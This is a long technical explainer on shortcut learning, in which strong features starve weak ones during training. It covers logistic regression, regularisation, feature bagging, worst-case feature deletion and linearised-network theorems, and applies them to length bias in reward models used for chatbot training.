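# How strong features crowd out weak ones in training, and why reward models and policies rely on shortcuts

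## What a feature, a weight and a shortcut are

Classifiers are models that sort inputs into categories, such as spam or legitimate mail, tumour or healthy tissue, and better or worse answers. A classifier combines many measurable properties of its input, and training sets how much each property counts. Often several properties indicate the right answer, and training can make the model rely mostly on a few of them and very little on others that may be just as valid. If those few predict the right answer only in the training data, the model does well on inputs like those it was trained on and badly on others. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that many seemingly unrelated failures of neural networks are symptoms of it.

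A reward model learns from comparisons between responses to score how good a response is, and developers use its scores to train chatbots. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), for example, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct answer of ordinary length (171 words on average), an incorrect answer of about the same length, and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A model that tracked correctness would rank the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often with or without the padding. One older model did no better than chance on the ordinary answers but picked the padded correct answer over the incorrect one at a high rate. The padding did not make the answers more correct, so the gain came from length or something correlated with it. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training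 data to counter length bias, made the opposite error and scored padded answers lower.

### Features, weights and the shared error

A feature is a measurable property of an input, such as its length, that a model can use to predict the label, which is the right answer attached to a training example. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures several other features by counting paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and markers for bold text. In older systems, people chose the features by hand, but in a neural network, the hidden layers between input and output compute them from the raw input.

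A weight is the number by which the model multiplies a feature, and the score is the sum of these products plus a constant. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, score a film review using six features, including the count of positive words (3, with weight 2.5), the count of negative words (2, with weight −5) and the logarithm of the review's length (4.19, with weight 0.7). The score is 0.83, which the sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−s)), converts into a probability of 0.70 that the review is positive. The weights are invented for teaching, but length contributes 2.9 to the score, and without that contribution the model would classify the review as negative.

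To train the weights one needs a measure of how wrong the model is. Write the label y as +1 or −1 and the score as s. The margin is m = y · s: positive when the answer is right, and larger when the model is more confident. The logistic loss is

log(1 + exp(−m)).

If the film review really is positive, its margin is 0.83 and its loss 0.36; if it is negative, the margin is −0.83 and the loss 1.2. Gradient descent then nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. For weight j, attached to feature x_j, the slope of the loss is

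−σ(−m) · y · x_j.

The factor σ(−m) is the error, which is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong label. Jurafsky and Martin take one such step from weights of zero, on a positive review with three positive words and two negative ones. The error is 0.5, the slopes are −1.5 and −1.0, and with a step size of 0.1 the two weights move to 0.15 and 0.10. The weight on negative words also rises because those words appear in a positive review, and later examples have to correct this.

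The error, σ(−m), has no subscript j because it is the same for every weight on a given example, whatever each weight's feature contributed to the margin. If one strong feature has already brought an example's margin to 4, the error has fallen from 0.5 to 0.018. Every other feature in that example then gets about 1/28 of its original push, however informative it is. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes the same effect in neural networks, where examples that a quickly learned feature already handles provide too little signal for the network to learn the remaining features. Undertraining means that a useful feature ends with a smaller weight than it would have had without stronger features, and gradient starvation is undertraining caused by the vanishing error.

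Sharing the error also makes the method work well. O'Connor (2020), in *Logistic Regression Classifiers*, lists among its advantages that correlated features do not "double count". When two features carry the same evidence, the method divides the weight between them, whereas fitting each one separately would count that evidence twice. Some features that look neglected are only sharing weight with others, which does no harm as long as the features continue to agree.

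### Holding the weights down

The logistic loss never reaches zero. If a set of weights gets every training example right, doubling every weight lowers the loss further. Because nothing in the loss itself stops the weights from growing, practitioners restrain them.

Weight decay (also called L2 or ridge regularisation) adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, (λ/2) Σ w_j², where λ sets the strength. It pulls each weight towards zero with a strength of λ times the weight, so the pull is weak on small weights. The L1 penalty uses the sum of absolute weights, λ Σ |w_j|, and its pull is λ for a weight of any size. A weight leaves zero only if the loss pulls on it harder than λ, which is why the L1 penalty sets many weights exactly to zero. Early stopping ends training before the weights have finished growing, typically when the loss on data kept out of training begins to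 rise, so weights that were growing slowly are still small. All three help prevent a model from fitting noise, but they also affect weak features. When a strong feature already handles most examples, the other features can lower the loss only a little further, so there is little to offset a penalty on their weights.

All of this concerns discriminative training, which fits the probability of the label given the input and adjusts all the weights jointly to reduce one shared error. A generative classifier instead models what the inputs in each class look like, then uses Bayes' rule to determine which class makes a new input most probable. The lecture slides *Classifying with Regression* illustrate the difference with photographs of cats and dogs. The generative model has to cover whiskers, ears and eyes, while the discriminative model may use only the dogs' collars to tell the classes apart.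 Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, argue that the generative objective requires a model to account for the whole image, so it cannot learn only the collar. They add that a model that learns every feature may still not use them all equally to classify.

### Core features, shortcut features and the shifted test

The collar is a shortcut feature, which means it predicts the label in training but may not do so elsewhere. A core feature determines the right answer both in training and afterwards. Some papers call shortcut features "spurious" and core features "causal" or "stable". Geirhos and colleagues built a small example from pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A plain three-layer network easily classified new pictures of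 the same kind. When the shapes appeared in other places, its accuracy fell to chance because it had been classifying by location.

At least three rules fit those training pictures perfectly: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the pictures marks shape as the intended rule. An ordinary test set comes from the same source as the training set and has the same coincidences, so a model's score on it doesn't show which rule the model learned.

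A shifted test can show whether a model relies on a shortcut, because it removes or reverses the link between the shortcut and the label. Suppose a core feature and a shortcut feature each agree with the label in 95% of training examples. A model that uses only the core feature and a model that uses only the shortcut both score 95% on an ordinary test. If the test is changed so that the shortcut agrees with the label half the time, the core-feature model still scores 95% but the shortcut model scores 50%. If the link is reversed, the shortcut model scores 5%. *BiasReducer* (2026) applies this idea to reward models, using a test set of human comparisons of chatbot answers in which people preferred the shorter or less heavily formatted response. Such tests only cover shortcuts that somebody has thought of, so a model can pass a test for length and still depend on a feature that nobody has varied.

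*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties of a feature that earlier work tended to conflate. One is predictivity, which is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data. For a feature that takes positive and negative values, the paper defines predictivity as the probability that the feature's sign matches the label. Length in preference data has low but real predictivity. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that always choosing the longer response agreed with the label in 56% to 63% of cases across three datasets.

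Availability is how easily a model can extract a feature from the input. Hermann and colleagues vary it by scaling the feature up or by passing it through layers of nonlinear transformation. Scale matters even in a linear model. Multiplying a feature by 10 makes its weight change ten times as fast, and that weight then multiplies a value ten times as large, so the feature's contribution to the score grows a hundred times as fast. Under weight decay, the same contribution needs a weight a tenth of the size, which incurs a hundredth of the penalty. If training runs to a minimum with no penalty, the rescaling makes no difference to the contribution, because the weight ends up ten times smaller. The effect of availability therefore depends on the limits on training as well as on the data.

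Whether a network can take a shortcut also depends on its architecture. In the stars-and-moons network, each pixel has its own weights, so a location rule needs only positive weights in two corners and negative weights in the other two. Shape is harder to learn. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have taken this shortcut.

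### Reward models as logistic classifiers

A policy is a model that chooses actions, or words, given a situation. A chatbot is a policy because it assigns probabilities to possible responses to each prompt. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Singhal and colleagues describe it, has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model to pairs of responses in which one is marked as preferred. They then train the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving far from the starting policy. If the reward model puts positive weight on length, this training therefore pushes the policy to write longer responses.

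The first stage usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If two responses A and B to the same prompt have rewards R_A and R_B, the probability that people prefer A is

exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)).

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(R_A) gives 1/(1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B))), which is σ(R_A − R_B). Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula gives to the response people preferred. If m is the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the rejected one, this quantity is log(1 + exp(−m)), which is the logistic loss again. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, m is the same weighted sum applied to the differences in those features between the two responses. A reward model fitted to pairs is therefore a logistic classifier whose input is the difference between the two responses' features.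 In a large reward model, the features are the activations of the last hidden layer, so this holds exactly for the final set of weights, but the earlier layers also change during training.

The slope for weight j is now −σ(−m) times the difference in feature j. If the preferred response is both more accurate and two hundred words longer, the same error raises the weights on accuracy and length, even though no annotator asked for length to count. A property that the two responses share cancels out, so the model learns nothing about it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, derive that comparisons fix the true reward only up to a shift that depends on the prompt alone. They also stress the more troublesome fact that many reward functions explain the same comparisons, and that a spurious feature may be indistinguishable from a relevant one in the data.

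### Using a feature, containing it, and being wrong to use it

Arguments about shortcuts often conflate three claims that each need separate evidence: that a model's output depends on a feature, that its hidden layers contain the feature, and that the dependence is a mistake.

Shifted tests measure a feature's effect on the output. To look for a feature in the hidden layers, researchers use probes, which are simple readouts of the activations. Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's final hidden state over padded correct answers, subtracted the average over concise ones, and used the result as a direction for length. Such a direction shows only that the hidden state contains information about length, which the model might ignore. So they removed the direction from the hidden state and scored the answers again. The gap between padded and concise answers shrank while accuracy on the concise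 ones held up, which is evidence that the model was using length. A core feature that doesn't influence the output may still be present in the hidden layers, or it may never have formed. The difference matters for repair, because new final weights could use the feature only if it is present.

Depending on a shortcut is a mistake only when the model does so more than the best possible classifier would with the same data. Suppose a model can read the core feature only imperfectly, so that its reading matches the label 90% of the time, and a shortcut matches 85% of the time with independent errors. Bayes' rule then gives the core reading a weight of 2.2 and the shortcut a weight of 1.7 (each is the logarithm of the odds of a match). When the two agree, the label they indicate has a 98% probability of being correct. When they disagree, the label indicated by the core reading has a 61% probability.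 A model that ignored the shortcut would have a higher training loss, and more data of the same kind would never bring the shortcut's weight to zero. Hermann and colleagues therefore define shortcut bias as the model's reliance on the shortcut minus that of an optimal classifier.

For reward models, even the optimum is open to dispute. Singhal and colleagues grant that length may be legitimate to reward, since a longer answer can be more informative. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if it adds no information about the true reward once the prompt and the other listed features are known. By that definition, length can count as relevant just because the list omits a feature that length is a proxy for, such as completeness. Undertraining can explain only reliance beyond the optimum. If the best classifier for the same comparisons would also reward length, fixing this requires different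 data.

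## How a regularised linear classifier undertrains weak features

Adding a useful feature to a classifier can make it worse on new data. This is usually explained as overfitting, because more features give the model more chances to fit coincidences. Sutton, Sindelar and McCallum (2006), in *Reducing Weight Undertraining in Structured Discriminative Learning*, described a second cause, weight undertraining. They argued that a few highly indicative features can keep a model from properly training the weights of many weaker ones, even when the weaker ones together carry just as much information. The resulting model performs poorly when the strong features are noisy or absent.

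Sutton and colleagues illustrate this with an example from Dean Pomerleau, who trained neural networks to steer a vehicle. On one dirt road, the network drove well in one direction but swerved from side to side in the other. It had based most of its steering on a ditch that was always on the right in training, but the ditch was on the left when the vehicle turned round. The network also had features for the edges of the road, which were active in both directions, but only weakly because the dirt road was hard to make out. They think the ditch was such a good guide in training that the network never learned how steering should depend on the road edge.

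The effect also appears in logistic regression on artificial data. Ten weak features, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, determine the label's probability through their sum S. An eleventh feature equals αS plus a little noise (variance 0.04), so it summarises the other ten. A penalised classifier was trained on 1,000 examples and tested with and without the eleventh feature, and the results were averaged over 100 datasets for each value of α. For small α, removing the feature did not change accuracy. For large α, accuracy dropped sharply without it, although the ten weak features still contained the same information.

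Raising α above 1 increases the strong feature's scale (its availability) but hardly changes its predictivity, because its correlation with S is already 0.998 at α = 1. The drop in accuracy also depends on the small sample. Because the ten weak features are interchangeable, a fit to unlimited data would give them equal positive weights, and removing the strong feature would then lower the model's confidence without changing any of its answers. With 1,000 examples, the weights on the weak features can be smaller than the sampling error.

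### Two features that are both always right

Two features and no noise are enough to calculate the effect exactly. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let x₁ = 3y and x₂ = y. Both features are perfectly predictive, but x₁ is three times as large. The score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and training minimises the logistic loss plus weight decay of strength 0.1:

log(1 + exp(−m)) + (0.1/2)(w₁² + w₂²).

Since y · y = 1, every example has the same margin, m = 3w₁ + w₂, so one example can stand for the whole dataset.

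Suppose first that x₂ is the only feature, so that m = w₂. At the minimum, the push from the loss equals the pull from the penalty:

σ(−w₂) = 0.1w₂.

The solution is w₂ = 1.63, where both sides equal 0.163. The model then gives the right answer a probability of σ(1.63) = 0.84.

With both features there are two conditions, and they share the same error σ(−m):

3σ(−m) = 0.1w₁ and σ(−m) = 0.1w₂.

Dividing the first condition by the second gives w₁ = 3w₂, so the margin is 3 · 3w₂ + w₂ = 10w₂. The second condition becomes σ(−10w₂) = 0.1w₂, which gives w₂ = 0.34 and w₁ = 1.01. The margin is 3.36 and the confidence in the right answer is 0.97. The feature x₁ contributes 3.02 of the margin and x₂ contributes 0.34. The ratio is 9 to 1 because x₁ is three times as large as x₂ and its weight is also three times as large.

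Adding x₁ cuts the weight on x₂ by four fifths, from 1.63 to 0.34. The weight on x₁ falls only slightly when x₂ is added, from 1.09 to 1.01.

This does no harm while both features are present. If x₁ is missing at test time (x₁ = 0), only w₂x₂ remains. The margin is then 0.34 and the confidence falls to σ(0.34) = 0.58, whereas a model trained on x₂ alone would still have a confidence of 0.84. The answer is still right in this noiseless example, but noise that lowered the margin by more than 0.34 would flip it. If x₁ is reversed, like the ditch, the margin is −3.02 + 0.34 = −2.69, and the model gives the right answer a probability of only 0.06, even though x₂ is still as reliable as before.

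Weakening the penalty helps only a little. Reducing its strength tenfold, to 0.01, raises the weight on x₂ from 1.63 to 3.36 when x₂ is the only feature, but only from 0.34 to 0.52 when x₁ is also present. The 9 to 1 split doesn't change, because the penalty strength cancels when one condition is divided by the other.

### An L1 penalty, and no penalty

An L1 penalty of 0.1 removes the weak feature altogether. The penalty adds a gradient of 0.1 toward zero on any non-zero weight, so w₁ stops growing when 3σ(−m) = 0.1. The error σ(−m) is then 0.033, which gives a margin of log 29 = 3.37 and a weight of 1.12. The loss gradient on w₂ is the same error times 1, or 0.033, which is less than 0.1, so w₂ stays at zero. If the model had trained on x₂ alone, w₂ would have reached log 9 = 2.20. When x₁ is missing, the L1 model's score is zero and it can only guess.

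A unit of weight on x₁ adds three times as much margin as a unit on x₂ for the same L1 penalty, so the optimal classifier gives x₂ no weight. Weight decay kept x₂ only because it barely penalises small weights.

Training without a penalty produces the same split. Each step of gradient descent adds 3σ(−m) times the step size to w₁ and σ(−m) times the step size to w₂. Because both weights start at zero, they stay in the ratio 3 to 1 throughout training, and their contributions to the margin stay in the ratio 9 to 1. Stopping when the margin reaches 3.36 gives the same weights as weight decay.

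Without a penalty, w₂ keeps growing, but much more slowly when x₁ is present. With small steps, and t equal to the step size times the number of steps, the margin m satisfies m + exp(m) − 1 = t when x₂ is alone and m + exp(m) − 1 = 10t when both features are present. Alone, x₂ reaches a weight of 1.63 at t = 5.75. In joint training its weight is only 0.40 at that point, and it takes about 200,000 times as long to reach 1.63, because x₁ has almost eliminated the error that drives the updates to both weights. This slowdown is the simplest form of gradient starvation. If x₁ is reversed, the margin is −8w₂, so longer training only makes the model more confident in its wrong predictions.

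Xu and Sarikaya, in *Targeted Feature Dropout for Robust Slot Filling in Natural Language Understanding*, found undertraining in a language system that had no explicit penalty. The task was to pick out items such as the destination city from spoken travel queries. They trained with the perceptron algorithm, which changes the weights only when the model makes a mistake, and averaged the weights over the course of training, which they note may act as a mild regulariser. Almost every city name occurred more than five times in the training data, so the name itself was a strong feature and the surrounding words were weak ones. When they replaced the city names in the test queries with a token for unseen words, the score for destination cities fell from 97.0 to 80.7. (The score is F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of the true items that it finds.)

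Such a fall alone doesn't prove undertraining, because a city's name may carry information that the context lacks. But when Xu and Sarikaya retrained the model while randomly hiding features that depended on the name, the score on unseen cities rose to around 94, so most of the missing information had been in the context.

### When weight decay spreads weight

Practitioners often recommend weight decay for the opposite effect, to spread weight more evenly between features so that no single one matters too much. *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) describes regularisation as a common way to do this. It works under some conditions, and the worked example would meet them with one change.

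The 9 to 1 split was entirely due to scale. If x₁ is divided by three, both features equal y, the two balance conditions are identical, and each feature gets a weight of 1.06. The classifier's confidence is then 0.74 when either feature is missing, compared with 0.58 when x₁ was missing before the rescaling.

Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, prove the general version for linear regression. If two features are identical, any strictly convex penalty, such as weight decay, gives them equal weights. With the L1 penalty, any split of the weight between them, including putting it all on one, gives the same minimum. For features that are similar but not identical, they show that the gap between the two weights has a bound proportional to √(2(1 − ρ))/λ, so it shrinks towards zero as the correlation ρ approaches 1. They assume standardised features,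 meaning ones shifted and rescaled to have mean zero and equal spread.

Spreading weight can itself be a mistake. Ridge regression, which is ordinary least squares with weight decay, shows this on two standardised features with a correlation of 0.9. Let the target equal the first feature exactly, so the true weights are (1, 0), and let the penalty be 0.5. The first feature's correlation with the target is 1 and the second's is 0.9, so the fitted weights solve

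1.5w₁ + 0.9w₂ = 1

0.9w₁ + 1.5w₂ = 0.9,

where each 1.5 is the feature's own variance plus the penalty. The solution is w₁ = 0.69/1.44 = 0.48 and w₂ = 0.45/1.44 = 0.31. Without the penalty the same equations give (1, 0). Weight decay has moved almost a third of a unit of weight onto a feature that has no effect of its own.

The true weights are the sum of a common part, (0.5, 0.5), and a difference, (0.5, −0.5). The two features nearly always move together, so the data vary a lot along the common direction (variance 1.9) and very little along the difference (variance 0.1). Ridge regression keeps 1.9/(1.9 + 0.5) = 79% of the common part but only 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 17% of the difference. The fitted weights are therefore about 0.40 + 0.08 on the first feature and 0.40 − 0.08 on the second. Zou and Hastie describe this effect as "decorrelation": the fit treats the features as if their correlation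 were 0.9/1.5 = 0.6, then shrinks both weights. If the correlation were that low, the second feature would help predict the target, so the fit gives it some weight.

If the first feature is a core feature and the second is a shortcut that merely accompanies it, weight decay has made the classifier rely on the shortcut. The penalty reduces the weight on the core feature even though that feature is the better predictor, so this is not a case of a strong feature crowding out a weak one.

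An L1 penalty does better in this case. In Zou and Hastie's formulation, a strength of 0.5 gives (0.75, 0), which shrinks the right weight and leaves the other at zero. Ng's *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* supports using L1 in logistic regression when most features are irrelevant, because the number of training examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features. L1 deleted a good feature, x₂, in the worked example, but the same property helps when the deleted features are useless. The penalty does not distinguish between these situations, and with noisy data and highly correlated features it may keep the wrong one. Zou and Hastie's elastic net combines the L1 and L2 penalties so that groups of correlated features tend to enter or leave the model together. They had genetics in mind, where a study may measure thousands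 of genes in fewer than 100 samples, and genes on the same biological pathway rise and fall together.

Weight decay favours the weights that produce a given score with the smallest sum of squares. With two equal features, putting half a unit of weight on each gives a penalty of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, while putting a whole unit on one gives a penalty of 1, so the weight spreads across both. If one feature is larger, the same score takes less weight on that feature, so the weight concentrates there. The weights end up proportional to the features' scales, and the contributions to the score end up proportional to the squares of the scales.

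A feature that summarises many others can also produce the same score with a smaller weight-decay penalty. In the artificial data of Sutton and colleagues, a classifier can produce the score S with a weight of 1 on each of ten weak features, for a penalty of 10, or with a single weight of 1/α on the strong feature, for a penalty of 1/α². Ignoring the small noise term, weight decay gives the strong feature a share of 10α²/(1 + 10α²) of the score, which is 9% at α = 0.1 and 91% at α = 1. Standardising the strong feature would reduce its share from 91% to 50%, but each weak feature would still get only half the weight it would have without the strong one. Standardising is also straightforward only when people choose the features, since a neural network computes its own and sets their scale during training.

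### Setting each weight separately

All the undertraining so far comes from adjusting the weights jointly. Naive Bayes, an older method that is also a linear classifier, sets each weight without reference to the others. It counts how often each feature occurs in each class and assumes that the features are independent once the class is known. For a feature that is either present or absent, its contribution to the score is

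log [ p(x_j | y = +1) / p(x_j | y = −1) ].

This formula does not depend on any other feature, so adding a strong feature does not change the weights on the weak ones. Naive Bayes therefore cannot undertrain a feature in the sense used here.

The drawback of naive Bayes is that it double counts repeated features, which joint training avoids. Suppose a feature matches the label 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1) and the dataset contains it twice. Naive Bayes multiplies the odds and gets 16 to 1. Suppose a second, independent feature matches the label 90% of the time (9 to 1). When the two features disagree, the correct odds are 9 to 4 in favour of the second feature's label, but naive Bayes gets 16 to 9 in favour of the first's. Logistic regression with enough data would halve the weight on each copy and get the right answer.

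Double counting also means that naive Bayes offers no general protection from shortcuts. If a shortcut shows up in many features, as answer length does in counts of words, sentences and paragraphs, naive Bayes counts it once for each feature.

*On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) compares logistic regression with naive Bayes as the amount of training data grows. With unlimited data, the error of logistic regression is no higher than that of naive Bayes, because logistic regression converges to the best linear classifier and naive Bayes is also linear. But naive Bayes may get close to its own final error with far fewer examples. For n features, logistic regression needs a number of examples roughly proportional to n. Naive Bayes can need only about log n if most features are informative and their dependence on one another is limited, because each of its estimates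 comes from simple counts. Ng and Jordan report that experiments on 15 standard datasets, averaged over 1,000 random splits of each, support this analysis. Naive Bayes can be ahead on small samples and logistic regression on large ones.

Their theorems assume that test data comes from the same source as the training data, so they don't cover a feature that later fails, and they don't measure undertraining. They do show that joint training is at least as accurate when there is plenty of data from that source, which is a reason most practitioners accept the risk of undertraining. Modern networks can also serve as generative classifiers without assuming that the features are independent, but whether they avoid shortcuts has to be tested by experiment.

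### Feature bagging

As a remedy, Sutton and colleagues proposed feature bagging, which lies between joint and separate training. It divides the features into groups, called bags, trains one model on each bag, and averages the models. In Pomerleau's case, one model would receive the ditch as a feature and another the road edge, so the second model would have to learn to steer by the edge.

In the worked example, the two separate models have weights of 1.09 on x₁ and 1.63 on x₂. Averaging the models halves these weights to 0.55 and 0.82. The features then contribute 1.64 and 0.82 to the score, a ratio of 2 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 under joint training. With x₁ missing, confidence in the right answer is 0.69, up from 0.58. With x₁ reversed, the averaged model still gives the wrong answer, but with much less confidence.

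They tested the method on conditional random fields, which extend logistic regression from single labels to sequences. These models score each possible labelling of a sentence by adding up weighted features, then convert the scores into probabilities. Each feature can depend on the whole sentence and on two neighbouring labels. The first task was to find the names of people, places, organisations and other entities in Reuters articles, using 14,987 training sentences. One bag contained fragments of words, such as prefixes, suffixes and runs of two to four characters, and the other contained lexicons, which are lists of known names. The second task was to mark noun phrases in *Wall Street Journal* text, using 8,936 training sentences, and its bags contained part-of-speech tags and lexicons. In both tasks, the bags also shared basic features, such as the word itself and its capitalisation.

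| Task | Shared features only | All features, one model | Two bags, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names (F1) | 81.52 | 85.45 | 86.61 |
| Noun phrases (F1) | 89.60 | 94.34 | 94.77 |

Bagging removed about 8% of the remaining error in each task, and both gains were statistically significant. Sutton and colleagues add that in the noun-phrase task, the lexicons had not helped the single model and improved the score only when they were put in a separate feature bag.

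They combined the two models by multiplying their probabilities, each raised to a power, with the powers adding up to 1. For conditional random fields, this is the same as building one model whose weights are a weighted average of the originals. The single model trained on all the features could therefore have had exactly those weights, but the training objective favoured different ones. Likewise, in the worked example, the joint weights have a penalised loss of 0.09 and the bagged weights 0.13, so joint training will never produce the bagged weights. Three other ways of averaging, by sequence or by individual transition and with an ordinary or a geometric mean, did about equally well on the names task, scoring between 86.4 and 86.6.

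It is less clear that undertraining explains the gain. Averaging models usually helps by cancelling out their individual errors, and earlier researchers had used the same kind of average to reduce overfitting. Sutton and colleagues think this is probably not the reason, because all their models, including the bagged one, scored 99.9 on the training data. That argument is weak, because a model that scores 99.9 in training and 85 on new text is still overfitting a lot, and averaging could reduce this without lowering the training score. Sutton and colleagues also chose the bags by hand without comparing them with random ones. They did not test the language models with the strong features removed, so their direct evidence for the mechanism still comes from the artificial data.

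### Training against missing features

Globerson and Roweis object that ordinary regularisation is too generic because it ignores which features a given classifier depends on most. They instead choose the weights that minimise the loss when each training example has the K features that contribute most to its margin deleted. They use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), where m is the margin, as does the support vector machine, a standard linear classifier. Subtracting the K largest contributions from each margin keeps the problem convex, so a standard solver can find the best weights.

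The same idea gives a very different solution when applied to the worked example with the logistic loss and K = 1. The adversary always deletes the larger contribution, so training raises the smaller one until the two are equal. The weights are 0.52 and 1.56, and each feature contributes 1.56 to the score. The table gives the probability of the right answer under each method.

| Training method | w₁ | w₂ | Both present | x₁ missing | x₁ reversed |
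|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, weight decay | 1.01 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| Joint, L1 penalty | 1.12 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Separate, then added | 1.09 | 1.63 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Separate, then averaged (bagging) | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Worst-case deletion | 0.52 | 1.56 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

Training against worst-case deletion barely reduces performance here when both features are present, because x₂ is a perfect predictor that joint training had barely used. The reduction would be larger if the weak feature were noisy. When x₁ is reversed, even this method only reaches a tie, because its adversary deletes features but never reverses them.

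In their own artificial test, Globerson and Roweis used 20 features, one much more informative than the rest, and deleted that one from test examples with increasing probability. The support vector machine's error rose steadily, while their method's error stayed roughly constant. They then trained on pairs of handwritten digits, with 50 images of each digit, and deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels at random from the test images. Their method again lost less accuracy than the support vector machine. But they chose K on held-out images with the same number of deletions as the test images, so the method was tuned to about the amount of damage in the test.

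### When relying on the strong feature is sensible

One can object that none of this is a defect. If the strong feature will be as reliable in use as it was in training, spreading weight to weaker features lowers accuracy to guard against a failure that won't happen.

In the worked example, the objection holds unless x₁ is missing or reversed often enough at test time. When both features are present, the logistic loss is 0.034 for joint training and 0.082 for bagging. When x₁ is missing, the losses are 0.54 and 0.37, so bagging has the lower average loss only if x₁ is missing from more than about 22% of test examples. Reversals increase the loss much more, so their threshold is only about 3%.

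Test data can differ from training data even when both come from the same source. A name that occurs in the training sentences is an almost perfect clue in training, but new sentences contain new names. Sutton and colleagues therefore regard undertraining as a type of overfitting that occurs when some features are more indicative in the training set than in the test set. Their gains were on ordinary test sets with nothing removed. Globerson and Roweis's method also beat the support vector machine on a public collection of spam before they deleted any words. They suggest that either the mix of emails was changing over time or the support vector machine had overfitted its 50 training emails.

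Xu and Sarikaya measured how a strong feature both helps and harms a model, using about 20,000 weather queries in which the model had to find the place name. They added a feature marking words that appear in a dictionary of places, and varied the share of places in the data that the dictionary covered. As coverage rose from zero to 100%, the score on the ordinary test set rose from 96.7 to 98.8, but the score on queries whose place names were in neither the dictionary nor the training data fell from 94.4 to 1.3. Without the dictionary, the model had learned to recognise places from context, and training with full coverage almost entirely prevented this.

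Hiding the name and dictionary features in a random quarter of cases during training restored the score on unseen places to 94.9 but lowered the ordinary test score by 1.6 points. With a dictionary that covered half the places, hiding the features raised both scores, from 96.5 to 96.8 on the ordinary test and from 89.4 to 95.0 on unseen places. So the objection is correct about the complete dictionary and familiar places, but training without hiding the features loses much more accuracy on unfamiliar places than it gains on familiar ones.

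This remedy depends on knowing which features are likely to fail. On the travel queries, Xu and Sarikaya also tried hiding every feature with the same probability, which helped much less with unseen cities. They had to hide the features tied to certain kinds of item, those whose values nobody could list in full, and they had to identify those kinds in advance.

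## Theorems on shortcut reliance in linear and linearised models

The two-feature calculation shows how a strong feature can leave a weak one undertrained, but not which datasets cause this. Several groups have proved more general results for linear models and for networks that behave like linear ones. They agree that a classifier can rely on a shortcut feature even when a core feature alone would classify every training example correctly, but they disagree about why, and each proposed cause suggests a different fix.

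### A frequent feature and a rare one

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, coined the term gradient starvation for an effect of frequency. Suppose every example of one class contains feature A, and a fraction q of them also contains feature B. Neither feature ever occurs in the other class, so each is conclusive evidence. A network with one hidden layer trains until its confidence on every example of the class is at least 1 − δ. Its confidence on an input that contains only B is then at most

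σ(q · log((1 − δ)/δ)).

Examples that contain both features raise the contributions of A and B to the score equally. The remaining examples raise only A's contribution, and each raises it by more because its margin is smaller. A's contribution therefore grows at least 1/q times as fast as B's, where q is the fraction of examples that contain B. When A alone gives the required confidence, B's contribution is at most q times A's. If B occurs in a tenth of the examples and training stops at 99% confidence, the model's confidence on examples with only B is at most 61%. Training to 99.99% confidence raises this limit only to 72%.

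The proof assumes that inputs from the same class resemble each other, that inputs from different classes do not, and that each hidden neuron initially responds to one class only. The initial weights must also favour feature A. The resulting network's confidence on the rare feature stays above 50%, so its answer is still right unless other evidence points the other way. Tachet des Combes and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they describe the network as unable to classify the rare feature.

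They also trained a standard deep network on photographs of cats and dogs, after brightening every dog and darkening every cat. The network perfectly classified new photographs altered in the same way, but got only 43.2% of unaltered ones right. Tachet des Combes and colleagues attribute this to frequency, since every picture contained the brightness clue and far fewer contained any given detail of the animals. But brightness also affects every pixel, so its availability could explain the result equally well.

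### Feature strength in a linearised network

*Gradient Starvation* developed the idea into a theorem about penalised training. It considers a very wide network in the lazy regime, where the internal features barely move during training and the scores are a linear function of the weights. Write θ for the list of all weights, measured from their starting values, and Φ for the matrix whose row i holds the slopes of example i's score with respect to each weight. The scores are then Φθ. Training minimises the logistic loss (which is what cross-entropy amounts to when there are two classes) plus weight decay:

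Σ log(1 + exp(−m_i)) + (λ/2)‖θ‖².

The paper defines features by multiplying each row of Φ by its example's label and taking the singular value decomposition of the result, USVᵀ. The features are the columns of V, each of which is a direction in which the weights can move. The strength of feature j is its singular value s_j, which measures how much a move in that direction changes the margins overall. Column j of U shows how that change is distributed over the examples. The model's response to feature j, z_j, is the sum of the margins weighted by the entries of that column.

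Feature i starves feature j if increasing the strength of feature i, s_i², lowers the response to feature j, z_j, at the end of training. (The printed definition has an i where the second index should be j, so read literally, it describes a feature whose own response falls as it gets stronger.) The theorem covers two examples and two features, where each example consists mainly of one feature with a little of the other. If feature 1 is stronger than feature 2, increasing the strength of feature 1 lowers the response to feature 2.

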